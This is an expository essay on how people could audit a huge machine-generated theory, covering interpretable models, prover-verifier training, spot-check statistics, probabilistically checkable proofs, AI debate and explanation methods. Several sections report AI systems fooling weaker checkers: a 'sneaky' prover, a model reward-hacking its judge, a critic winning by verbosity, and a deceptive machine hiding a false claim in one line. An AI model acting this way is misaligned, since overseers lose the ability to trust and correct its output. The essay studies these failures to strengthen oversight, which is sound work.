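An additive model with 30 variables needs only 30 curves to show their separate effects, but the variables form 435 pairs, and each pair the model includes needs a surface. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these surfaces are often too jagged for anyone to check against what experts know. Koike's alternative makes every surface a smooth hill that can be steeper on one side than the other. On six tabular datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with jagged surfaces. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models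 do worse when many variables matter only in combination. People also find such combinations the hardest to follow.

### Rewarding a machine for being easy to follow

Limits on form don't guarantee that anyone can follow the result. Another approach is to reward a machine when a weaker reader can follow it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They used a large language model as the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one as the verifier, which judges them. Each round of training had three steps:

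1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

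For comparison, they trained another model only to get the right answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, though its answers were still mostly right. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). People judged the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had before it was trained, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as the other model's. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

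The method worked when the prover had roughly 60 to 1,000 times the verifier's computing power. At a ratio of 10,000, training became unstable, and when the two models were equal, people found the solutions hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say better settings might have helped. But if the limit is real, a small verifier may be no use for training a far more powerful model.

Kim and Lee found a way to avoid most of the loss in accuracy. They first trained a solver for accuracy alone, then a translator that rewrites its solutions for a weaker verifier while keeping the same answers. The solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a model they trained in the ordinary way got 22.3%. They used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to read.

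This fix is less suitable for scientific theories. The translator only has to reach the solver's answer, so its explanation may have little to do with how the solver reached it. A translated theory would be useful for safety only if the machine made its predictions from the translation, which could bring back the loss of accuracy.

Other studies suggest that readability doesn't come automatically with accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. They then checked whether another model could work out the answer from the written reasoning without seeing the question. On 17 of the tasks, this became harder after training. Adding a reward for clear reasoning fixed the problem without reducing accuracy, so readable reasoning doesn't have to be less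 accurate. But the reader in this test was a stronger model, which could fill gaps that would stop a weaker one.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models part of the reasoning from 12 larger ones and measured its usefulness by how often the small models could then finish the problem. More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39). The most accurate ranked eleventh for usefulness, though the third most accurate ranked first. Longer reasoning tended to be more useful (correlation 0.68), so a strict limit on length could make a theory harder for a weaker reader to use.

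In mathematics, useful reasoning was also easier for small models to check. In graduate-level science this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the small models lacked the relevant facts. An auditor of a theory about the liver could have the same problem, since they can't judge from the clarity of the writing whether a stated fact is true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that people can misjudge even a check that someone has set out for them. Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers, and most of the evidence that this kind of training helps people still comes from the 45-second judgements in 2024.

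### Whether accuracy and simplicity conflict

Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complex models. Rudin calls this trade-off between accuracy and simplicity a myth, at least for structured data, that is, tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She has worked on many problems in medicine, criminal justice and finance, and says she has never found a high-stakes one that needed a model nobody could understand.

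Her best-known example is the three CORELS rules, which predicted arrests in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the method did. Readable models would be less useful to a machine that could find such mistakes itself.

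Complicated models can also do worse in use than in tests. If each of the 130 entries on a COMPAS form has a 1% chance of being wrong, nearly three-quarters of forms will contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Other results for tables show readable models losing a little accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured how often a model ranks a case with some outcome above a case without it. The best unreadable model ranked the pair correctly 91.7% of the time and an additive model 90.0%, so the additive model made about a fifth more mistakes. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to have readable internal features. The network was more accurate than standard readable models on nearly all the tables tested, and matched or came close to most of the unreadable ones. The standard readable models had therefore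 been losing some accuracy, as Breiman would expect, but a better design recovered most of it, as Rudin would expect.

Breiman's comparison of trees and forests supports both his view and Rudin's, since a single tree did almost as well as a forest for diabetes but far worse for printed letters. Rudin's claim holds up well for tabular data, especially when a problem has many nearly equally good models, while Breiman's holds up better for images, proteins and global weather, where the most accurate models are still large networks. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks researchers can make some parts of those models interpretable without losing accuracy.

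The difference probably comes from work that people did before the modelling began. Someone had already decided that "number of earlier offences" was worth recording, so a three-rule theory can use that concept without having to define it. A theory based on pixels or DNA letters has to define its own concepts first. A machine scientist would often work from raw data like this, so Rudin's results for tables are only modest evidence that its theories could be both short and accurate.

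### When an unreadable theory predicts better

If a readable theory predicts worse than an unreadable one, a hospital or company has a reason to choose the unreadable one, and so do its competitors. Even a readable theory that is equally accurate may not be adopted. COMPAS stayed in use although the three rules were free, which Rudin attributes partly to money, since a company can charge for a secret formula but hardly for three published rules. COMPAS is a special case, however. Rudin thinks its formula would be readable if the owner published it, so courts could have had a readable formula with no loss of accuracy.

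She proposes banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. The ban would cover cases like COMPAS, but not cases where the readable theory is slightly worse. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing an unreadable model to report how accurate readable ones are. Buyers could then see how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a readable model, though they might still decide the loss was too great.

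Another reply is to insist on readable theories only where the stakes are high. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that machine learning grew up around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where an occasional mistake hardly matters. But lost accuracy also does the most harm in high-stakes work. If a readable test misses one more sick patient in every hundred than an unreadable one, another 1,000 go untreated among 100,000 such patients.

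Giving up accuracy for readability is worthwhile only if readability prevents greater harm, which it sometimes could. Rudin describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Such a network can score well in one hospital and fail in another, so its measured accuracy overstates what a hospital would lose by replacing it with a readable model.

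Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the effort required can fall over time. Developers have to repeat safety tests for every new AI system, but they can reuse an agreed specification and good verification tools with little extra work. They could share an audited model of the human body in the same way. Reuse helps most in subjects where the theory changes slowly.

The most promising reply is to let an unreadable theory choose actions and use a readable one to block those that are dangerous. Worden argues that a safety case can rest on an outer system with a veto, whatever the network inside it does. The readable theory then only has to identify dangerous actions, which may take far fewer lines than finding the best action.

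In the earlier drug example, a network could choose each patient's dose while a short rule based on the enzyme limited it. If levels above 1 milligram per litre were dangerous, the rule would allow at most 5 milligrams a day until a test showed that the patient didn't have the rare gene. A pharmacologist could check that rule in a few minutes. But ordinary patients waiting for the test would have only about a quarter of the drug level they would have on the usual 20 milligrams.

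## Spot-checking a theory too large to read

A theory of the liver might run to ten million lines even after its designers have shortened it as much as they can. Auditors could read a random sample and judge the rest by what they find. How much they learn depends mostly on how many lines are wrong.

### What 300 random checks can find

If a fraction p of the lines is wrong, and auditors recognise every wrong line they read, then n random checks miss all the errors with probability

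(1 − p)ⁿ

With 1% of lines wrong and 300 checks, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Share of lines that are wrong | Wrong lines in ten million | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.03% | 3 million |

An auditor who checks 300 random lines of a ten-million-line theory and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the lines are wrong, but that could still mean almost 100,000 wrong lines. If one line in a million contains a fatal error, 300 checks will almost certainly miss it. Checking three million lines would give at least a 95% chance of finding such an error, but at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, it would take one person almost three years.

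Errors with a common cause tend to be spread out. A machine that misreads one laboratory's units will repeat the mistake in thousands of lines. Before publication, the four colour proof had about 800 errors in 700 pages, so a sample of ten pages would almost certainly have contained some. The faulty drug rule in the earlier example takes up one line and harms one patient in 10,000, so a sample would probably miss it. A deceptive machine would also have good reason to keep a false claim to a single line.

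One wrong line can also affect many predictions. Suppose a tenth of them depend on a bad definition. A sample of 300 lines has a 0.003% chance of including that definition, but about 30 of 300 randomly chosen predictions will depend on it, and comparing them with measurements could reveal the problem. Auditors should therefore sample predictions as well as lines, although both samples will probably miss a bad rule that affects one prediction in a million.

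Readers can also check the high-stakes lines more heavily than the rest. If 10,000 lines concern fatal reactions and one of them is wrong, checking 300 of them at random has a 3% chance of finding the error. Reading all 10,000 would take about 28 hours.

### Making errors in a proof impossible to hide

Computer scientists have found a way to spread out the errors in formal proofs. *Probabilistically checkable proofs* (Sudan, 2009) explains that random consistency checks can reveal mistakes if the proof's format is carefully chosen.

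For example, a map of three countries, A, B and C, that all border each other needs three colours if neighbours must differ. Suppose someone claims two are enough, and colours A red, B blue and C red. If red is 1 and blue is 0, two neighbours have different colours exactly when their numbers add up to an odd number. The claim consists of three statements: A + B is odd, B + C is odd, and A + C is odd. The last one is false. Checking one border at random finds the mistake a third of the time, but on a map with a million borders and one mistake, it would find it once in a million attempts.

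Now suppose the person making the claim, the prover, also has to supply a table that gives, for every possible set of countries, whether their numbers add up to an odd or an even number. The checker then does the following:

1. Toss a coin for each border to decide whether to include its statement.
2. Add up the included statements. For example, "A + B is odd" and "A + C is odd" together imply that 2A + B + C is even. Since 2A is always even, B + C must be even too.
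3. Look up that set of countries in the table. Here the entry for B and C is odd, so the colouring is wrong.

The combined statement is false whenever it includes an odd number of false statements. This happens half the time, whether the map has one bad border or thousands. The chance that twenty rounds all miss a single bad border among a million is therefore less than one in a million.

The prover might fill the table with entries that don't match any colouring. To catch this, the checker picks two random sets and compares their entries with the entry for the countries in exactly one of them. If only a few entries are wrong, the checker can avoid them by working out each entry it needs from two random ones.

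This table doubles in size with every extra country, so for 300 countries it would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The **PCP theorem** (short for "probabilistically checkable proof"), which Sanjeev Arora, Madhu Sudan and three colleagues proved in 1992, avoids this growth and applies to every formal proof. Anyone can rewrite a proof in a moderately longer form that a checker can test by reading only a fixed number of symbols. According to Sudan's *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs*, a correct proof in this form always passes, and a purported proof of a false claim fails with a probability that doesn't depend on its length. In one version, reading four symbols catches a false claim half the time, so seven rounds are enough for 99% confidence.

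Arora opens a survey of these results by imagining a proof of the Riemann hypothesis several thousand pages long. When a far longer proof appeared in 2026, nobody needed the PCP theorem to check it, because proof-checking kernels could check every step in minutes. The theorem is more useful when the checker is much weaker than the prover.

In an **interactive proof**, a weak checker tests a strong prover's claim by asking it questions. Suppose a wine expert tells a friend that two wines taste different, but the friend can't tell them apart. The friend secretly pours one at random and asks the expert which it is. An expert who was only guessing would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. By 1990 researchers had shown that a much more elaborate kind of questioning works for any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it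 takes. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum then designed a version for provers with realistic computing power, in which a server runs a long calculation for a client and the client checks the result much faster than it could repeat the work.

The friend ends up almost certain that the wines differ but still can't taste the difference. Similarly, the checker of a PCP learns that the proof is correct but not why the theorem is true, and the rewritten proof is much harder to read than the original.

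Like a kernel, these methods test only whether conclusions follow from premises, so rewriting a derivation won't make a false premise, such as the faulty drug rule, any easier to find.

### Debate as guided spot-checking

A person could find a rare error much faster if another machine pointed to it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges who is right. They tested the idea using a program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters arguing for different digits chose them.

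Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a long calculation, and the other, Bob, points to a step he says is wrong. If each step combines two bits into one, the judge reads Bob's pointer, the two inputs and Alice's result. For a calculation with about a million steps, that is 20 bits for the pointer and three for the step. If Alice writes that "true and true" is false, the judge can see the mistake without looking at anything else.

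In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can decide. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a reasonable amount of memory. Without debaters, the judge could settle only questions whose answers have short proofs. This works because a false claim must have a false part, which must itself have a false part, and so on down to something the judge can check. The honest debater points to the false part at each stage.

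In the case of the drug rule, Bob could object that an enzyme can remove the drug only up to a maximum rate, and a pharmacologist would have to judge only that objection. But Bob can raise it only after learning about the enzyme. If both systems learned from the same data and neither learned about the enzyme, the pharmacologist will have no such objection to judge.

### Flaws that neither debater can locate

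Real debaters have limited abilities, so one may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give an example in which Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows one of her ten claims is false. But finding the false claim would help him factor the number, and nobody knows how to factor such numbers quickly. If he guesses, and Alice divides his chosen range into ten again, then after six rounds there is a one in a million chance that his range still contains the factor.

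Bob could tell the judge there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument, and the judge would have trouble telling the two apart. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, and found that they could build such misleading arguments for every problem they had been studying. They concluded that an argument is trustworthy only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. This brings back the sampling problem that debate was supposed to solve.

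In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest system can win with realistic computing power, even against a much more powerful opponent. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so the method works only when the argument is fairly short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do:

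1. Alice divides her claim into parts.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each part is true.
3. Alice chooses a part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen part until it is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, provided she named the right direction.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it will be only ten percentage points too low. In the next round his estimate will be about one point too low, so she gains little from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

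Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average score low without vastly more computing power than she has. However, the bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each step. This factor is about a billion for ten parts, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time. The British government's AI Security Institute lists reducing this factor as an open problem.

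An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is **stable**, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. In a stable argument, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. If Alice argues that most studies support a treatment, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4. In an argument with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could completely undermine the conclusion. Bob can therefore defeat some correct arguments, including many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of a debate and their own method for the rest.

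Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler method with a stronger guarantee. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too unstable, in which case she loses, or picks a part of it at random to examine more closely. If Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support the treatment when fewer than half do, at least a quarter of the studies she cites do not support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her with a single random check. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, a single wrongly cited study could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

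Suppose a debate has five levels, each claim splits into 99 parts at every level, and ρ is 4. Bob's chance of reaching a false claim is then at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1,024, so about 3,100 debates give him at least a 95% chance of catching Alice. Checking every part would take about 9.5 billion checks. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats the person's judgements as a black box. If a prediction depends on many uncertain lines and a mistake in any one would overturn it, there is no general way to avoid checking them all.

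### Experiments with people and weaker AI judges

Recent experiments have tested the simpler question of whether hearing two sides helps a judge at all. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after they consulted a single AI adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people and several AI models. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. These are some of the results:

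| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for the single adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 were not statistically significant. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the people began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Debate raised people's accuracy by about 16 points to 57.6%, which is still not much better than a coin toss. Combining the votes of several people, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, still far below what an auditor would need to approve a drug that could be dangerous.

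AI judges seem to benefit from a critic mainly when the critic knows more than they do. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

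The format matters too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative format, in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. The cooperative format was 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge but 2.8% and 3.7% worse for two stronger ones.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy held up for much longer and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. The peak was 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the known answers.

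But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing longer and longer criticisms, until the researchers limited each criticism to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle point. That would be a serious drawback in a debate about the liver, where an objection may depend on how several proteins interact.

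The judges in these experiments could read the whole question and answer, so the results are fairly good evidence that a well-informed critic can help, but they don't show that debaters could lead a judge to one bad line among ten million.

### Which parts to read in full

Some lines affect so many conclusions that auditors should always check them, rather than rely on a random sample to include them. The most obvious example is the statement of what the theory predicts and under what conditions. A theory of how healthy adults process drugs could pass every check and still be dangerous if applied to newborns.

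Auditors should also read the definitions. If the theory defines "toxic" too narrowly, thousands of later lines will look correct to a spot-checker who assumes the usual meaning, and two debaters who share the definition may never question it. For example, the first version of the main theorem in the work on prover-estimator debate was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the mistake.

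The third priority is the **assumptions that most conclusions depend on**. The faulty drug rule might come from a general assumption that the liver removes every drug at a rate proportional to its level in the blood. A pharmacologist who read that one assumption would know to question the rules for thousands of drugs. In Li and colleagues' method, Bob similarly checks each part with a probability that reflects how much the conclusion depends on it.

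If line frequencies follow about the same pattern as English word frequencies, the hundredth most common line would appear about a hundredth as often as the most common one. The top 1,000 of the ten million lines would then account for roughly 45% of all uses, and one person could study them in about four weeks at ten minutes a line.

If a typical prediction uses 20 lines, about 11 of them would still be outside this core. When lives depend on the prediction, someone can read those 11 too. They still need to ask whether the prediction left out a line it should have used, and a well-informed opponent in a debate might be able to point to that line.

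## Questioning a large theory and explaining it piece by piece

Someone can get one answer from a ten-million-line theory without first reading any of it. They can ask what it predicts for a particular patient, what would happen at a lower dose, and which premises led to the prediction. But it is hard to know what these answers show about the parts of the theory that nobody asked about.

### What a question and an answer look like

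LawZero has this kind of use in mind when it describes the Predictor as a network of theories that people can query. A question consists of a statement and a context to assume, and the answer is the probability that the statement is true in that context. An auditor might question a correct theory of the earlier liver drug about the statement "the drug level will exceed 1 milligram per litre":

| Context or request | Answer |
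|---|---|
| The patient takes 20 milligrams a day | 0.0001 |
| The patient takes 20 milligrams a day and has the rare gene | almost 1 |
| The patient has the gene, and a doctor cuts the dose to 4 milligrams | almost 0 |
| Reasons for the second answer | "An enzyme removes the drug" and "The gene leaves 5% of the enzyme", each with its own probability |

The wording of a question matters because the training data separate facts from reports of what people said. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to reject "the Earth is flat" but accept "someone wrote that the Earth is flat." An auditor should therefore ask whether a drug is safe, not whether its manufacturer has called it safe.

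The auditor can also ask about an answer's reliability. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the system would estimate how trustworthy each answer is and could reject questions it can't answer reliably.

Users don't see every answer. In one of LawZero's examples, someone asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the user sees only "noprediction". Auditors would presumably need access without this filter, since they have the most to check on dangerous subjects.

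### How far 10,000 questions go

If a prediction depends on 40 yes-or-no facts about a patient, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², possible patients. Ten thousand questions, each about one patient, cover roughly one in a hundred million of them.

Far fewer questions are needed if the theory has a simple structure. If each fact adds a fixed amount to a risk score, 41 questions are enough to work out every patient's score: one about a patient with none of the 40 facts, and one about each fact alone. If facts can also interact in pairs, it takes 821 questions, and if they can interact in threes, 10,701. So 10,000 questions could be nearly enough for all 10¹² patients. If every fact can only raise the risk, one question about a patient with all 40 gives an upper limit on everyone's risk, though it may be too high to be useful.

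The answers alone can't prove that the theory has such a structure, but a program may be able to confirm it from the theory's text. *XAudit* (2022) also finds that the number of questions an audit needs depends on which models are possible and what kind of explanation comes with each answer. Its worst-case figures are discouraging, but in its experiments explanations greatly reduced the average number of questions.

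Auditors can also ask about whole groups, but the answer is an average. An average risk of 0.01% could mean the same tiny risk for everyone or near-certain harm for one person in 10,000. It is safer to ask whether any group has a risk above 1%.

A program could look for such a group by starting with one patient, changing each fact in turn, keeping the change that raises the risk most, and repeating. If ten facts each raise the risk a little, it will find the dangerous combination in about 400 questions. But if the ten are harmless until all of them are present, the program can't tell which changes to keep, because none of them raises the risk until the other nine are in place.

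This search can find only dangers that the theory predicts. The faulty drug rule predicts the same level for everyone on the same dose, so searching through genes would find nothing. Asking about an extreme dose might still expose the mistake. At 1,000 milligrams a day, the rule predicts a steady level of 8, but a pharmacologist who knows that the enzyme can remove only 500 milligrams a day would expect the drug to keep building up.

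### Comparing answers with one another

Auditors can check whether answers are consistent with each other even when nobody knows which ones are correct. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes several tests for forecasts. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to one, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated ten such tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the first of these tests 58% of the time and the rewording test 56% of the time. The model failed a test when it was at least as inconsistent as someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. o1-mini dates from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

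More consistent models also tended to forecast better. The most informative test checked whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. Failures on this test correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Some other tests had almost no correlation with error. Part of the pattern is probably due to more capable models doing better at most things.

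A forecaster can pass several tests without knowing anything. One that always answers 50% passes both the adding-up test and the rewording test, though it fails the test with A and B because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to improve its results on particular tests, the model did not reliably forecast better or do better on the other tests.

If a machine predicts from a written theory, these tests check only its calculations, as a kernel does, so the faulty drug rule would pass all ten. The tests would still be useful for the Scientist AI, because its network only approximates the right probabilities. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing answers to questions that differ only in wording, language, or whether they concern a fact or someone's claim. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it can't adjust a later answer to match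 an earlier one.

### How a local explanation works

A local explanation accounts for one answer without describing the whole theory. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, define it as a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model within that region. LIME, a popular explanation program, works roughly like this:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the case.
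2. Get the model's answer for each copy.
3. Fit a simple formula to those answers.
4. Report how much each input counts in the formula.

For an ordinary patient taking 20 milligrams of the liver drug, the formula would show that each extra milligram raises the level by about 0.0087 milligrams per litre. This is accurate for doses near 20 milligrams, but at 400 milligrams the formula predicts a level of 3.5 milligrams per litre, while the full theory predicts 16.

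With a written theory, a program can instead list the premises behind an answer. The reader can then remove a premise and see whether the answer changes. But a prediction of low risk also requires that no exception applies, and a short list of premises leaves those exceptions out.

Suppose two theories both predict that a drug has a 1% risk of damaging the liver, plus two percentage points for heavy drinkers and three for people over 70. The second theory has one extra line, which raises the risk to 90% for anyone with four particular gene variants. Each variant occurs independently in one person in ten, so one person in 10,000 has all four.

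An auditor asks for an explanation of the risk for a 75-year-old who doesn't drink and has two of the variants. A program produces the explanation by changing each of 40 facts about the patient in turn. Under both theories, the risk is 4%, of which age contributes three points. Heavy drinking would add two points, and changing any one gene would make no difference. The two theories give matching explanations for any patient with at most two of the variants, which is 99.6% of people. If the auditor tries 100 random patients, there is a 69% chance that every explanation matches.

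Those explanations take 4,100 questions and have a 31% chance of exposing the difference. Asking the theory for the risk of 4,100 random patients would have a 34% chance. It is much better to invent patients who have a 50% chance of carrying each variant, since one in 16 of them will have all four. A trial can't do this because it has to use real patients. But if the danger required 20 variants, only about one invented patient in a million would have them all.

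A more useful explanation would also list the exceptions that came closest to applying. The 75-year-old's doctor would then see the line about the four variants and learn that the patient has two of them.

People outside a company often can't put their own questions to its model and see only the decisions and explanations that customers receive. To check an explanation, they need several cases from the region it covers. If that region is defined by 40 independent measurements, and half the population falls within the range for each, only about one person in a trillion falls inside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers can't verify such explanations even if they pool their information, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Someone with the written theory would have that access.

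### Why scores for each input can mislead

Feature attribution, another common kind of explanation, scores each input by its contribution to the model's answer. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are **complete**, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the model's answer and its average answer. They are also **linear**, meaning that if a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

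Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that if the model could be any reasonably flexible neural network, no complete and linear method can guarantee better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise or lower the model's answer.

An example with a single input shows why, because the input's score is then just the answer minus the average answer. Suppose doses are spread evenly between 0 and 40 milligrams, and a patient takes 10. In one theory, the risk rises steadily from 0% at no dose to 8% at 20 milligrams, then falls steadily back to 0% at 40. In another, it falls steadily from 8% at no dose to 0% at 20 milligrams, then rises steadily back to 8% at 40. Both theories have an average risk of 4% and predict 4% for this patient, so the dose scores zero in both. But a slightly higher dose would raise the risk under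 the first theory and lower it under the second.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the immediate neighbourhood of an input, including LIME, did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

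Correlated inputs cause another problem. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at once. Suppose two blood tests nearly always agree, and equally good models rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model will then change from model to model, while a fixed ranking will be wrong about some of them. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two tests unranked, which may often be the most accurate summary of a posterior mixture.

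Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, five random tries have at least a 90% chance of detecting such a change for a single input. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 tries, and the number grows exponentially as inputs are added.

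### Whether explanations help people find flaws

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to use misleading shortcuts. In one case they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, so that the network could use the tag to recognise their age group. They then compared explanations from flawed and normal networks. On images without the tag, the two sets of explanations were too similar to reliably show that anything was wrong. Some methods also raised false alarms about normal networks.

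They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on shortcuts, and none of the explanations helped the others detect the problem. Among those who knew, only one method helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. That method measures how strongly a network's answer depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance.

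*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a common score for comparing how well explanations of different kinds detect unknown shortcuts, and suggests that some kinds of explanation may be effective.

A written theory should make such shortcuts easier to spot, because "the X-ray has a hospital tag" would appear among the premises whenever the tag affected the answer. But an auditor who checked only X-rays without tags might never see that premise. As in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, the auditor would have to look at the right case or already suspect the problem.

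### Summaries that open into more detail

A layered summary would give readers an overview and help them choose where to look. The top layer might have ten statements, each expanding into ten more. Seven layers would cover ten million lines, and a reader could reach any one line by reading 70 statements, which takes about 12 minutes at ten seconds each.

The reader still has to choose the right branch at every layer. If each summary has a 95% chance of preserving the sign of a particular danger, the sign has only a 74% chance of surviving all six steps from the bottom layer to the top.

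Summaries are less likely to hide a danger if they report the worst case. If every statement gives the highest risk anywhere below it, a 90% risk on one line also appears in every layer above, and a reader can trace it to its source. Someone must name the harm in advance. The method also misses dangers that arise only when lines from different branches combine, unless a program calculates those combinations separately.

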